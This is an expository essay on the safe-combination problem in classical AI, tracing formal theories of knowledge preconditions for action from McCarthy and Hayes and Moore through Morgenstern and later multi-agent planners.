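# The Safe-Combination Problem: What an Agent Must Know in Order to Act

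## The problem as first stated, 1969

The safe-combination problem is a puzzle from artificial intelligence about how much an agent has to know before it can act. John is standing in front of a locked safe. He is physically able to turn the dial, and some sequence of turns would open the door, but he doesn't know the sequence. Can he open the safe?

John can open the safe in the sense that some action within his physical powers would open it, but someone who needs the contents can't rely on him to get them, because he doesn't know the combination. The case separates two conditions on action that are usually met together. A physical precondition is a condition in the world that must hold for the action to be possible, such as John being next to the safe. A knowledge precondition is something John must know before he can use the action to reach his goal, such as the combination. McCarthy and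 Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, were the first computer scientists to put the case into logic. Robert C. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, criticised their treatment and built a theory around the same example.

### What planners took for granted

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The classic early one is STRIPS, which a group at the Stanford Research Institute wrote for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, represent the world as a set of logical formulas and describe each action by what it requires and what it changes. Pushing an object k from place m to place n looks like this:

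| Part of push(k, m, n) | Formulas | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | ATR(m) and AT(k, m) | robot and object are both at m |
| Deletions | ATR(m), AT(k, m) | neither is at m any longer |
| Additions | ATR(n), AT(k, n) | both are now at n |

STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the formulas it has. If the proof gets stuck, the program looks for an action whose additions would let the proof continue, and takes that action's precondition as a new goal. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a report written before the program was finished, work through a small case. The robot is at a, box B at b and box C at c; the goal is to have B at k and C anywhere but c. The resulting plan is to go to c, push C to b, and push B from there to k. The second step happens to leave the robot beside B, so it doesn't need a separate step to get there.

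The set of formulas represents both the state of the world and the robot's information about it, so it cannot represent a true fact that the robot doesn't know. Moore observed that almost all planners assumed complete knowledge of everything relevant to the task, and that many treated a statement as false if they could not infer it. Five years later, *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, 1985) still described virtually all planning systems this way. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) lists other simplifications: only one action happens at a time, nothing changes except through the plan, and actions take no time. It does add that the program monitoring Shakey's progress never considered gathering more sensor data when it could not determine whether a sentence was true.

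If "dial the combination" has the precondition that John is at the safe and adds the fact that the safe is open, a planner of this kind produces a one-step plan, whatever John knows. Moore considered adding "John knows the combination" to the preconditions but found this far too specific. Telephoning a man requires knowing his number, and pushing a block somewhere requires knowing where that is. A programmer would have to write each such condition by hand, with nothing to connect them. The next section discusses Moore's proposal that in all these cases the agent must know which action to take.

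### From keys to combinations

McCarthy and Hayes had approached the matter two years before STRIPS with a different formalism, the situation calculus. A situation is the state of the world at one moment, and the expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that comes about when person p carries out action σ in situation s. Their first safe has a key. With John as the person, the rule is:

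`has(John, k, s) ∧ fits(k, safe) ∧ at(John, safe, s) → open(safe, result(John, opens(safe, k), s))`

If John has a key that fits the safe and is at the safe, then the safe is open after he uses the key on it. Now change the lock. For a combination c, with "fits2" and "opens2" marking that fitting and opening are now different relations, the rule becomes:

`fits2(c, safe) ∧ at(John, safe, s) → open(safe, result(John, opens2(safe, c), s))`

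McCarthy and Hayes drop the condition with "has" for two reasons. First, it is unnecessary, because a safe opens for whoever manipulates it in accordance with its combination, without needing to hold anything. Second, it is unclear what the condition would mean. If the combination is 34125, it makes sense to say that 34125 fits the safe and that John might dial 34125 (or 34111, which they assume would not work). But it is unclear what it would mean for John to *have* 34125, because a number, unlike a key in someone's pocket, does not belong to one person rather than another.

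So the parallel with keys breaks down exactly where John's ignorance ought to come in. Their repair begins with a function, combination(safe), which picks out the number by description. The rule now covers any combination safe:

`at(John, safe, s) ∧ csafe(safe) → open(safe, result(John, opens2(safe, combination(safe)), s))`

Next they introduce the notion of a feasible strategy. A strategy may be one that would achieve the goal and still not be feasible for a particular person, who lacks some knowledge or ability. Dialing combination(safe) they regard as infeasible, because John might not know what that is. They then add a second function, idea-of-combination(John, safe, s), for whatever John takes the combination to be in situation s. Dialing *that* is feasible, since John presumably knows his own idea. It need not succeed: if his idea is 34111, he can dial it and the door stays shut. What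 closes the gap is an equation, and the equation is their way of expressing that John knows the combination:

`idea-of-combination(John, safe, s) = combination(safe)`

The proof that John can open the safe now takes one step. Dialing combination(safe) opens the safe under the rule, and the equation allows John's idea of the combination to be substituted for combination(safe). A strategy that is feasible for John therefore opens the safe.

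The equation is weaker than knowledge, though, because it also holds if John merely has a correct hunch that the number is 34125. Moore makes the general point with a compulsive gambler who firmly believes every time that his number will come up. On the rare occasions when it does, he still did not know that it would. John can also open the door by acting on a lucky hunch, but he has no good reason to rely on it.

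### Telephone numbers and the price of substitution

McCarthy and Hayes's second example is a person who wants to talk to somebody, looks up the number in the telephone book, and dials it. Looking up the number is a knowledge-producing action, because the caller then knows more about the resulting situation than before. In their notation, the caller's idea of the number equals the number after the lookup. At first they could not derive that the conversation takes place, because their premises did not guarantee that the other person was still at home, or that the caller still had a telephone, after the lookup. They wrote both facts into the rule for looking up numbers and called the additions "quite ad hoc". This is an instance of what they named the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. STRIPS got around it with lists of what each action deletes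 and adds, and anything not listed was assumed to stay the same.

They used the phrase "ad hoc" again for the idea-of functions themselves, and this second complaint matters more to the safe. Their language had a property they wanted to keep, referential transparency: if two expressions name the same thing, either can replace the other in any true statement and the statement stays true. Suppose John's telephone number is 3217580 and Mary wants to call him. The natural device would be a single general function, idea-of, that applies to any concept at all. Then one could write:

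`idea-of(Mary, phone-number(John), s) = phone-number(John)`

`idea-of(Mary, 3217580, s) = 3217580`

The first line is supposed to mean that Mary knows John's number. The second means only that she understands a certain seven-digit number. But phone-number(John) is 3217580, so in a transparent language we can substitute one for the other and derive the first line from the second. It would then follow that anyone who understood the number knew it was John's.

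To block the derivation, McCarthy and Hayes built the concept into the function's name. The function idea-of-phone-number(Mary, John, s) has no argument for the number itself, so nobody can substitute the digits. This requires a separate function for each kind of concept, such as telephone numbers or combinations.

McCarthy and Hayes had run into referential opacity, the property of a context in which two names for the same thing cannot always be exchanged. They repeat a stock example from philosophy, in which George IV wondered whether the author of the Waverley novels was Walter Scott. Scott was the author, but the king did not wonder whether Scott was Scott. McCarthy and Hayes saw that feasibility is opaque too. A strategy that contains idea-of-phone-number is feasible and one that contains phone-number is not, even where the two terms are equal. They kept the formal language transparent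 by treating feasibility as part of the metalanguage, the language used to talk about the formulas. But they thought the formalism itself would need opacity in the long run, because a program has to reason about whether its own strategies are feasible.

### Moore's two objections

Moore thought feasibility was too weak a test. Suppose a safe's combination is 11L-22R-33L. Dialing that sequence opens the safe, and anyone who understands dials can feasibly dial it. The 1969 reasoning therefore implies that anyone who understands dials can open the safe, even if they don't know the combination.

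Moore's criticism is only half fair. McCarthy and Hayes had made feasibility depend on how a strategy is described, and they knew the fact that Moore used against them. Earlier in their paper, they consider a man who cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he does not know it, and they grant that he could dial that particular number. They had hardly overlooked the role of knowledge, but they gave no rule for getting from feasible strategies to what a person can do. The obvious candidate is that a person can reach a goal if some feasible strategy would achieve it. That rule gives exactly Moore's absurd result, because the strategy, described in digits, is both feasible and effective.

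How much this matters depends on whether the program is reasoning about itself or about someone else. The program McCarthy and Hayes had in mind searches for a strategy that it can prove will work, then executes it. If it proves that dialing 34125 opens the safe, the number was among its premises, so it can rightly conclude that it can open the safe. The problem arises when the program has the number and must determine whether John can open the safe, because the test does not require that John be able to work out that these digits will open it. McCarthy and Hayes come close to this requirement later, when they list what it might mean to say that a program "can" do something. On one reading, a subprogram that would achieve the goal merely exists. On another, the program's own memory contains enough to prove that the subprogram would achieve it. They do not apply this distinction to the safe.

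The other objection, to the idea-of functions, is valid. Nothing in the logic connects idea-of-combination with combination, although their names are similar. Each term that might figure in someone's knowledge therefore needs its own idea-of function. The general function does not solve the problem, as Moore shows with two safes. If both happen to have the same combination, then in a transparent language John's idea of the first combination must equal his idea of the second, even though he may think the combinations differ. McCarthy and Hayes had themselves conceded that the approach was clumsy.

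### Possible worlds and rigid designators

Philosophers already had a better way to analyse knowledge. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka used possible worlds, that is, ways things could be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. This would be circular as a definition, but Moore, who adopted it, wanted only to describe how knowledge behaves and left its definition to epistemology.

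Suppose a safe's combination has five digits, and John sees the owner dial 3, 4, 1 but misses the last two. A hundred worlds are compatible with what he knows, one for each ending from 00 to 99. The first digit is 3 in all of them, so John knows that it is 3. The combination is odd in only fifty of them, so he does not know whether it is odd.

McCarthy and Hayes set out this analysis in their survey of philosophical logic. They called the relation between worlds "shrug", which links two situations when a person in one might, for all he knows, be in the other. They required the relation to link every situation to itself, so that no one can know a falsehood, and to be transitive, so that anyone who knows something knows that he knows it. They also noted that no one had yet managed to analyze "knowing how" in this way, and it seemed to them related to their own "can". Whatever follows logically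 from John's knowledge is true in every world compatible with what he knows, so the analysis implies that he knows all the consequences of his knowledge. Real people don't, but Moore accepted the assumption as an idealization, like the frictionless case in physics.

Worlds also bring out an ambiguity in saying that John knows the safe has a combination. It may mean that John knows the safe has some combination or other. This is true: in each of the hundred worlds some number opens the door, a different number each time. Or it may mean that there is a number that John knows to be the combination, which requires one and the same number in all hundred worlds, and there is none until he sees the last two digits. In symbols the difference is only one of order:

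`Know(John, ∃x (combination(safe) = x))`

`∃x Know(John, combination(safe) = x)`

Following Hintikka, Moore takes the second form as the meaning of "John knows what the combination is".

Some true answers that John could give do not put him in that position. If he knows that the combination is 34125, there is a number he knows it to be, but there may be no such number if he knows only that it is the same as the combination of the safe next door. In Moore's version, John knows that Bill and Mary share a telephone number but does not know what it is. "34125" names the same number in every possible world, which makes it a rigid designator, a term Moore takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. "The combination of the safe" names 34100 in one of John's worlds and 34101 in another. Moore says that a person who does not know which number ten is does not know a fact about English, while a person who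 does not know how many cubes are in a pile does not know a fact about the world.

This resolves the substitution puzzle. "The combination of the safe" and "34125" name the same number in the actual world but different numbers in ninety-nine of the hundred worlds compatible with what John knows. One therefore cannot replace the other after "John knows that", and the logic needs no special function for John's idea of the combination.

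## Moore's theory, 1977 to 1985: knowing which action to take

The John who saw the owner dial 3, 4, 1 knows that dialing the combination would open the safe. He still doesn't know what to do, because "dial the combination" is a different sequence of turns in each of his hundred worlds. Moore thought this problem was typical, and that almost every knowledge precondition amounts to knowing which action to take. On this view, John needs the combination because without it he doesn't know which action "dial the combination" is. Knowing the combination therefore doesn't have to be listed as a separate precondition of dialing, as being at the safe does.

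The 1980 report, a revised MIT thesis, sets the theory three test problems. A program should be able to infer that:

1. John can open the safe by dialing the combination, if he is at the safe and knows the combination.
2. If John tries a number and it is the combination, he will know afterwards that it is.
3. If John is at the safe with a piece of paper, and knows that the combination is the only thing on it, he can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialing.

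Moore wanted all three to follow from general principles about knowledge and action, with no axiom to the effect that opening safes takes combinations.

### Executable descriptions

Someone who wants to call Smith may know to dial Smith's number but not know whether it is 221-1111 or 221-1112. Passwords raise the same problem. The problem is less obvious when a robot moves blocks, and early planners did not check whether the robot knew enough to put block A at point B. But a robot told to "move my favorite block back to its original position" may, like John, not know which action to take.

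Moore extends the test for knowing what the combination is to actions, so an agent must have a rigid designator for the action. If that is all the knowledge the action requires, the designator must be an executable description, which the agent can follow as a computer follows a program. Physical preconditions are separate from this knowledge. John can have the description but be unable to open the safe because he is in another town, just as a correct program can fail at run time.

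Many actions are general procedures that everyone knows, applied to particular things. Moore assumes that anyone who knows which number to dial, and on which safe, knows which action to perform. The logic expresses this by treating Dial as a rigid function, so applying it to rigid designators for a number and a safe gives a rigid designator for an action.

Putting block B on block C is harder, because a robot may know which blocks these are but not where they are. Moore defines the action Puton as four steps: moving the hand to B's location, grasping, moving the hand to the location of C's top, and letting go. The steps are rigid functions and the definition refers to the locations, so anyone who knows the definition must also know the locations to know what to do. Moore therefore does not add a separate rule about locations.

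This ignores the fact that many different hand movements count as dialing 34125. It also leaves out skill, because Moore treats the ability to read, like the ability to ride a bicycle or play the piano, as a physical precondition.

### The operator Can

Moore's five-page conference paper of 1977, which has the same title as the 1980 report, defines ability as a relation between an agent and a goal. William Rapaport transcribed its axioms in a course sheet for the University at Buffalo (2003), and added that the English "can" goes back to a Middle English verb meaning "to know how". Slightly simplified, the definition is:

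`Can(A, P) ↔ ∃c Know(A, Res(Do(A, c), P))`

Do(A, c) is the event of A carrying out the command c. Res(e, P) means that the event e can happen and P would be true afterwards. So A can achieve P if there is a command that A knows would bring P about. The quantifier stands outside "Know", as it does in "John knows what the combination is", so A must know of one particular command that it would work.

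By 1980 the operator had a third place, for the action. For a single action the rule amounts to this:

`Can(A, Act, P) ↔ ∃x Know(A, x = Act ∧ Res(Do(A, Act), P))`

A must know which action Act is and that doing it will result in P. If the combination is in fact 34125, the John with a hundred worlds fails this test under either description of the action. He knows that dialing the combination would open the safe, but he doesn't know which action that is. Although he knows which action dialing 34125 is, he doesn't know that it would open the safe. The test therefore avoids the absurd result that Moore had found in McCarthy and Hayes's proposal. It also makes Can depend on how the action is described, since "dial the combination" and "dial 34125" describe the same action.

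Plans with several steps need rules of their own, because an agent rarely knows at the outset everything it is going to do.

| Plan | A can achieve P by the plan if and only if |
|---|---|
| Act₁, then Act₂ | by doing Act₁, A can reach a situation in which A can achieve P by doing Act₂ |
| if Q, Act₁; otherwise Act₂ | A knows that Q is true and can achieve P by Act₁, or A knows that Q is false and can achieve P by Act₂ |
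| while Q, repeat Act₁ | A can achieve P by the plan "if Q, do Act₁ and start the loop again; otherwise do nothing" |

Doing nothing achieves P only if A already knows that P is true. The important rule for the safe is the one for sequences, `Can(A, (Act₁; Act₂), P) ↔ Can(A, Act₁, Can(A, Act₂, P))`. The agent has to know what to do first and know that it will then know what to do next.

In 1977 Moore put the requirement that the agent know whether Q is true in the rule for what a conditional action brings about. He later moved it into Can, which was an improvement, since what an action does to the world should not depend on what the agent knows. He also dropped a 1977 axiom under which anyone who doesn't know something knows that he doesn't. The axiom fails for a man who is wrongly convinced that the combination is 34111, because he doesn't know that it is but thinks he does.

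### Dialing the combination

The rules for Dial concern the world and mention no knowledge at all. They use two relations from the possible-world analysis: T(w, P) means that P is true in world w, and R(e, w, w′) means that w′ could result if event e happened in w. Moore treats situations as possible worlds, so one set of worlds serves for both knowledge and action. In the 1977 notation, an agent a can dial x on s if x is a possible combination, s is a safe and a is at s:

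`∃w′ R(Do(a, Dial(x, s)), w, w′) ↔ T(w, Comb(x)) ∧ T(w, Safe(s)) ∧ T(w, At(a, s))`

Dialing includes trying the handle. If w′ results from a's dialing x on s in w, three things hold:

`T(w, Is-comb-of(x, s)) → T(w′, Open(s))`

`¬T(w, Is-comb-of(x, s)) ∧ ¬T(w, Open(s)) → ¬T(w′, Open(s))`

`T(w, Open(s)) → T(w′, Open(s))`

The right number opens the safe, a wrong number leaves a locked safe locked, and a safe that is already open stays open. These rules hold in every possible world, so everyone knows them. Moore adds that an agent at the same place as an object knows the object is there. He admits that this is false of a safe behind a picture, but few people would think of that exception if asked what it takes to open a safe.

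Suppose that John is at the safe and that there is a number he knows to be its combination. The proof that he can open it by dialing the combination goes as follows.

1. Say the number is 34125. It is the combination in every world compatible with what John knows, and so in the actual world too, because nobody can know a falsehood.
2. John is at the safe, so he knows that he is.
3. Take any world compatible with what he knows. "The combination" names 34125 there, as it does in the actual world.
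4. Dial is a rigid function, so "dial the combination" also names the same action there as in the actual world.
5. In that world John is at the safe and 34125 is a possible combination. He can therefore dial it, and the safe is open afterwards.
6. The world was an arbitrary one, so John knows which action dialing the combination is and knows that it will open the safe. The rule for single actions requires no more.

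Moore's formal version has 28 lines. For the John who missed the last two digits, the argument breaks down at the first step.

### What John learns from one attempt

Moore describes what an agent learns from an action by comparing the worlds compatible with its knowledge before and after the action. Some actions give the agent no new information about the world. A robot that moves a block can usually predict the resulting arrangement, so it learns only that it has made the move. The worlds compatible with its knowledge afterwards are the results of making that move in each world compatible with its knowledge beforehand.

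Dialing is a knowledge-producing action, because the agent also finds out whether the safe is open. With K(a, w, w′) for "w′ is compatible with what a knows in w", and w′ again the result of dialing in w, the rule is:

`K(a, w′, w″) ↔ [T(w′, Open(s)) ↔ T(w″, Open(s))] ∧ ∃v [K(a, w, v) ∧ R(Do(a, Dial(x, s)), v, w″)]`

After the dialing, a world is compatible with agent a's knowledge if it results from the same dialing in a world that was compatible with a's knowledge before, and if the safe is open in it if and only if the safe is really open.

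Suppose John, with his hundred worlds, tries 34125 on a safe that he knows is locked. If the door opens, the worlds in which it stayed shut drop out, leaving only the one where 34125 is the combination, so John now knows the combination. If the door stays shut, that world drops out and the other ninety-nine remain, so he knows that 34125 is wrong. Both results depend on a further rule that dialing changes only whether the safe is open, since otherwise the attempt might have altered the combination. They also depend on John knowing that the safe was locked, because an open safe stays open whatever he dials. Moore was pleased that this conclusion was not "explicitly, or even consciously" part of the axioms.

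Moore uses litmus paper to illustrate tests in general. A test is an action whose observable result depends on something the agent can't observe. The agent sees the paper's color and infers the acidity from it. A planner like STRIPS could skip this inference by listing "the agent knows whether the solution is acid" among the facts that dipping the paper adds, but a programmer who wrote such lists would have to decide in advance which actions are tests. In Moore's theory an agent can use an action as a test if it knows how the result depends on the hidden fact, knows afterwards that it has performed the action, and knows what the result was. Somebody who walks in later and finds red paper on the table can't infer the acidity, because they don't know what happened to the paper. Neither can somebody who watches the paper turn red but doesn't know how its color depends on acidity.

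### Reading the combination and then dialing it

In the third test problem John starts out ignorant, but he knows where to look. He knows that the paper carries the combination:

`Know(John, ∃x (combination(safe) = x ∧ Info(paper, x)))`

The quantifier is inside "Know", so John need not know which number is the combination. Info relates the piece of paper to the expression written on it, and Moore's reading of the quantifier ensures that the expression is a standard name, such as "34125". A note that says "same as the safe next door" would not qualify.

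An agent who knows how to read and is in the same place as an object can read it, and then knows what is written on it. John knows which paper to read, so he knows his first action. In every world compatible with what he knows, the number on the paper is the combination in that world. After he reads it, only worlds with the same number on the paper remain compatible with what he knows. The combination is therefore the same in all of them, and the proof of the previous problem applies. John can work this out before he starts, so he knows that reading the paper will enable him to open the safe by dialing. The rule for sequences then gives the result, in 59 lines. If John did not know what the number on the paper was for, the plan would fail, because he would read "34125" and still not know that it opened anything.

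### Three numbers, or a million

Suppose instead that the paper lists 34111, 34125 and 34152, and that John knows only that one of them is the combination. This case is not Moore's, but Moore's rules imply an answer to it. No single dialing will do, for the reasons that apply to a hundred worlds. But John can open the safe by dialing all three numbers in turn. By the rule for sequences, this means:

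`Can(John, Dial(34111), Can(John, Dial(34125), Can(John, Dial(34152), Open)))`

John knows what each step is. If 34111 is right, the safe opens at once and stays open through the other two dialings. If 34125 is right, it opens at the second attempt and stays open through the third. If neither is right, 34152 must be. John knows the rules for Dial, so he knows at the outset that the safe will end up open, though not which number will open it. He doesn't have to look at the door between attempts, though looking would allow him to stop early.

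Whether John knows enough to open the safe therefore depends on the plan. He knows enough to carry out "dial all three" but not "dial the combination". The 1980 operator can express this difference because it takes the plan as an argument. The 1977 operator does not, and a command may be a sequence, so under the earlier definition John simply can open the safe.

The John who missed two digits could also get in by trying all hundred possible numbers, which at ten seconds each would take less than seventeen minutes. With a million combinations, the same plan takes up to ten million seconds, or about 116 days. Moore's rules treat both cases the same because they don't account for time or effort. Strictly applied, they imply that almost anybody can open almost any combination safe, given a list of the possible numbers. When we say intuitively that John can't open the safe, we mean that he has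 no plan short enough to be useful.

The verdict also assumes that nobody stops him in those 116 days. Moore conceded that the formalism could not handle simultaneous actions. *Know-How*, a later study of ability in systems with several agents, gives an everyday example in which someone slides a mug across a table and it arrives in one piece unless somebody else puts a hand in the way.

### The 1985 revision

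*A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985) kept the main claim and the possible-world analysis but replaced the separate rules for complex plans, which Moore had come to regard as "somewhat ad hoc". For instance, the rule for conditionals had to state independently that the agent must know whether the condition is true.

The new idea was to treat a complex plan as a description of a sequence of actions, so that the original test applies to it: does the agent know which sequence this is? There are now two ways to satisfy Can(A, Act, P). A may know which action Act is and that it will result in P, as before. Or A may know only how to begin:

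`∃x Know(A, Do(A, (x; Act₁)) = Do(A, Act) ∧ Res(Do(A, x), Can(A, Act₁, P)))`

That is, A knows of some first action x that doing x and then Act₁ amounts to doing Act, and that after x it will be able to achieve P by doing Act₁. Conditionals no longer need a rule about knowledge. The action described by "if the light is on, dial 34125; otherwise dial 34111" depends on whether the light is on, so an agent has to know that in order to know what to do. The new definition also works better when both branches are the same. By the 1980 rule, John could not use the plan "if it is raining, dial 34125; otherwise dial 34125" without knowing whether it was raining. By the 1985 definition he could, because the plan describes the same action either way.

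The chapter also makes smaller changes. It renames knowledge-producing actions "informative actions". It uses a single simplified rule for dialing that no longer mentions where John is, and it shortens the proof about the safe to sixteen lines. It also proves the litmus case formally, assuming the agent knows that the test does not change the solution's acidity. Without that assumption, the agent would learn only that the solution had been acid before the test.

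### What the theory left out

In 1980 Moore proposed treating the idealization that agents know every consequence of their knowledge as a presumption that a program could withdraw. For example, someone who knows the laws of arithmetic but little mathematics presumably doesn't know that every positive integer is the sum of four squares. But a logic based on possible worlds offers no good way to withdraw the presumption. Suppose John knows P, knows that P implies Q and knows that Q implies R, but fails to take the last step. R is still true in every world compatible with what he knows. A program can avoid concluding that John knows R, but the logic cannot represent which inference he missed.

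John McCarthy pointed out to Moore that checking an answer is different from producing one. A person can check whether a number solves a high-order polynomial equation by substituting it, but finding the solution may take a great deal of algebra. "John knows that this number is the solution" can describe either ability. Moore mentions the point as a limit on the logic of knowledge, but it also affects his account of action. Suppose the paper gives the combination as the only whole-number solution of such an equation. The equation has the same solution in every possible world, so in Moore's logic John knows the combination, and which action to take, as soon as he has read the paper. In fact he has a rigid designator that he cannot execute until he solves the equation. Moore's theory assumes that an agent with a rigid designator can execute it, which is true only of an agent that calculates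 without effort.

It is also hard to establish that someone *doesn't* know something. Moore was certain that he could not work out from what he knew whether the President was sitting down at that moment, and he had not reached this certainty by going through all the consequences of his knowledge. The logic could not express "John knows what Bill said" either, because it required a specific statement as the thing known.

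Moore only outlined the system for carrying out the deductions, and simulated its examples by hand. As designed, the system checked plans it was given but did not search for them. Moore worried that such a search might run through infinitely many possible worlds, and suggested one solution, which was to propose plans in a weaker formalism without possible worlds and then test them in the full theory.

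## Morgenstern's revision and later planning agents, 1986 to 2026

Moore's John always reads the paper and dials the number himself, whereas people who don't know a combination often ask someone who does for help. In *A First Order Theory of Planning, Knowledge, and Action* (1986) and *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (1987), Morgenstern asked what an agent must know to perform an action and what it must know to carry out a plan.

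The answers can differ even for somebody working alone. In *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, a set of tutorial notes from about 1993, Davis and Morgenstern give the example of Edith, who doesn't know Frank's telephone number but has a directory that lists it. She can't dial Frank's number yet, but she can carry out a plan to look it up and then dial it. She can't carry out a plan to look up Harvey's number and then dial Frank's, because she still won't know Frank's number after the first step.

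Moore's rule for sequences already gives these results. But it doesn't cover a plan in which Mary does the dialing, because Can applies to plans that one agent performs entirely. Requiring John to identify every action in the plan, including Mary's, would be too strict, because he would have to know the combination before he could count on Mary to dial it for him. Morgenstern extended the theory to plans that involve several agents, including those in which one agent asks another for information.

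### What it takes to know how

According to *Know-How*, Morgenstern's condition is roughly that an agent knows how to perform a plan if it knows all the rigid designators the plan requires. In *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*, Lochbaum (1995) recast Morgenstern's account as five observations to help explain why people interrupt a task to ask questions. In this version, a "recipe" is a set of steps for performing an action, along with any constraints on those steps.

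1. Agents need recipes for the actions they perform.
2. Every agent has some basic actions that it can perform without a recipe.
3. Agents must be able to identify the things an action involves, such as the safe and the number.
4. An agent may know an action under some descriptions and not under others.
5. Agents know that the knowledge they need for a complex action comes from the knowledge they need for its steps.

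Together these suggest a recursive definition of knowing how to act. An agent knows how to perform a basic action if it can identify the things involved. It knows how to perform a complex action if it has a recipe and knows how to perform each step. Moore had assumed that everyone knows general procedures such as dialing. The recursive definition allows for the case where John knows the number but not which way to turn the dial first.

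Lochbaum's main example is a conversation in which an expert helps an apprentice remove the pump from an air compressor. When the expert mentions removing the flywheel, the apprentice asks how. The expert tells him to loosen two screws and pull it off. The apprentice then finds only one screw and asks where the other is. He asked the first question because he lacked a recipe, and the second because he couldn't identify one of the things involved. Lochbaum's formal version uses belief instead of knowledge, because people working together may act on false beliefs.

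What an agent must know to identify something depends on the purpose. You need a postal address to mail a letter to John's house, but to visit him it may be enough to know that he lives in the only yellow house on Cherry Street. Moore required a rigid designator whatever the action. Magnusson and Doherty (2009), in *Planning Speech Acts in a Logic of Action and Change*, report that Morgenstern modified this requirement slightly and asked for a "standard identifier". They adopt herridentifier requirement in a planner for cooperating robots, where a standard identifier is a name that the robot's own procedures can use. "Helipad2" qualifies because the robot can look up its coordinates, but "the location of the crate" does not.

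This also helps with the case where a note gives the combination as the solution of an equation. That description is a rigid designator, but it is not a standard identifier because nobody can dial the combination until they have worked out the digits.

### Asking Mary, or leaving it to her

Suppose John is at the safe and doesn't know the combination, but knows that Mary does. He could ask her for it or ask her to open the safe. He needs to know different things about Mary in each case.

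If he is going to ask for the combination, he must know that there is a number Mary knows it to be:

`Know(John, ∃x Know(Mary, combination(safe) = x))`

The quantifier is inside John's knowledge but outside Mary's. Mary knows the number in each of John's hundred worlds, but the number differs from world to world. John must also know how to reach her and, because she could refuse to answer, that she will truthfully give him the digits. He can then conclude that once she answers, he will know which action dialing the combination is. The rest of the argument is the same as for the piece of paper.

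John also has to be able to ask for the combination. He can't ask Mary to tell him that the combination is 34125, because he doesn't know that it is. Magnusson and Doherty handle this with two actions. One is telling the hearer a particular statement, such as "the combination is 34125". The other is telling the hearer the value of a term, such as combination(safe), and an agent can request this action without knowing the value.

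If John leaves the job to Mary, he must know that she can open the safe and that she will if he asks. He doesn't have to know the combination, how she would open the safe, or even whether she knows the combination herself. She might have it in a notebook, or know someone who would tell her. But Mary has to be able to get to the safe, whereas if John only wanted the combination, she could tell him by telephone.

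Magnusson and Doherty's planner handles both kinds of cooperation in one example. A flying robot has to get a crate into a storage building, where it isn't allowed to fly. It plans to carry the crate to a helipad that ground robots can also reach, and then to request that a ground robot take it into the building. It relies on a rule that ground robots can move crates between places where they are allowed to drive, so it doesn't need to know how the ground robot will do this.

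The ground robot doesn't know where the crate is. It plans to ask the flying robot, which it can do only if it believes that the flying robot knows. It can't yet schedule "drive to the helipad", so it schedules a request to itself for after the answer arrives. The request is to drive to wherever the crate is. The theorem prover found both plans in 2 minutes and 35 seconds on a laptop.

But the programmers had supplied the belief that the flying robot knew where the crate was, and had no general method for working out who is likely to know what. They also assumed that robots always accept requests. While the flying robot made its first plan, they had to remove from its knowledge the action of telling someone a value, because otherwise the search took too long.

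An agent that doesn't plan ahead needs to know less about Mary. *On the Epistemic Feasibility of Plans in Multiagent Systems Specifications* (Lespérance 2001) adapts Moore's safe example to two agents, only one of whom knows the combination. A specification in which the other agent dials "the combination" is physically possible and ends with the safe open, but that agent couldn't execute it. Lespérance therefore defines an operator, Subj, under which an agent takes a step only if it knows that it can. Under this rule, the agent without the combination can't dial because, like John, it doesn't know which action dialing the combination is.

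In the corrected specification, the ignorant agent waits until it knows the combination and then dials, while the other agent tells it the number. The waiting agent doesn't have to know beforehand that anyone will tell it, since Subj assumes no planning or lookahead. An agent that wants to be sure in advance that it will open the safe still needs to know what the other agent will do.

### Knowledge as a relation to sentences

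Moore's logic could not express "John knows what Bill said", in the sense that John knows the thing Bill said to be true. A planner needs statements of this kind when it reasons about what it will learn from others, because it can't list in advance everything they might say. In Morgenstern's theory knowledge is a relation between an agent and a sentence, and the language has names for sentences, much like quotation marks. The statement then becomes:

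`∃s (Said(Bill, s) ∧ Know(John, s))`

Davis and Morgenstern compare the difference to that between "John said 'I am hungry'" and "John said that he was hungry". Direct quotation can contain any string of words. A theory of this kind can also express that John knows something Bill doesn't, or that someone knows a rule for diagnosing appendicitis from observable symptoms, without giving the rule. Moore's logic implies that agents know every consequence of what they know, but this kind of theory does so only if someone adds an axiom to that effect.

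Once sentences have names, though, a sentence can be about itself. Let Φ be the sentence "John does not know Φ". Davis and Morgenstern give the following argument, known as the Knower's Paradox.

1. Suppose Φ is false. Then John knows Φ.
2. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Φ is true. This contradicts the supposition, so Φ must be true.
3. The first two steps prove Φ from logic and the principle that what is known is true. John knows whatever follows from logic and the principles of knowledge, so he knows Φ.
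4. But Φ is the statement that he doesn't know Φ, so Φ is false.

The logician Richard Montague proved in 1963 that any theory that can describe its own sentences is inconsistent if it treats knowledge or necessity as a predicate on them and accepts the usual principles. A logic like Moore's avoids this inconsistency because its Know operator applies directly to a statement, and the language has no names for statements that would let a statement refer to itself.

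Davis and Morgenstern describe two usual remedies. One is to restrict the language so that sentences like Φ are not well formed. It is hard to do this without also excluding "John knows what Bill said", since Bill may have been talking about what John knows. The other is to allow sentences that are neither true nor false. Φ can then be one of them, and the argument fails at the second step, because showing that Φ isn't false no longer shows that it is true. Such a logic can keep the sentence about Bill, but some ordinary patterns of proof are no longer valid in it.

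The greater expressive power also had a practical drawback. Davis and Morgenstern knew of no effective way to automate reasoning in such theories, which involves a lot of splitting and joining strings. Morgenstern's theory nevertheless guided the implementation of a STRIPS-style planner. Magnusson and Doherty later used quoted sentences directly in their robots' theorem prover, with special rules for reasoning about beliefs.

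### Planning to dial a number not yet known

Fahiem Bacchus and Ronald Petrick instead limited what a planner could represent, so that it could find plans quickly. An agent that plans to read a note doesn't yet know its contents, only that it will know them after reading it. One solution is a plan with a branch for every possible result, but Bacchus and Petrick point out in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge during Planning and Execution* that such plans grow too large. For John's hundred worlds, the plan would have a hundred branches that differ only in the number.

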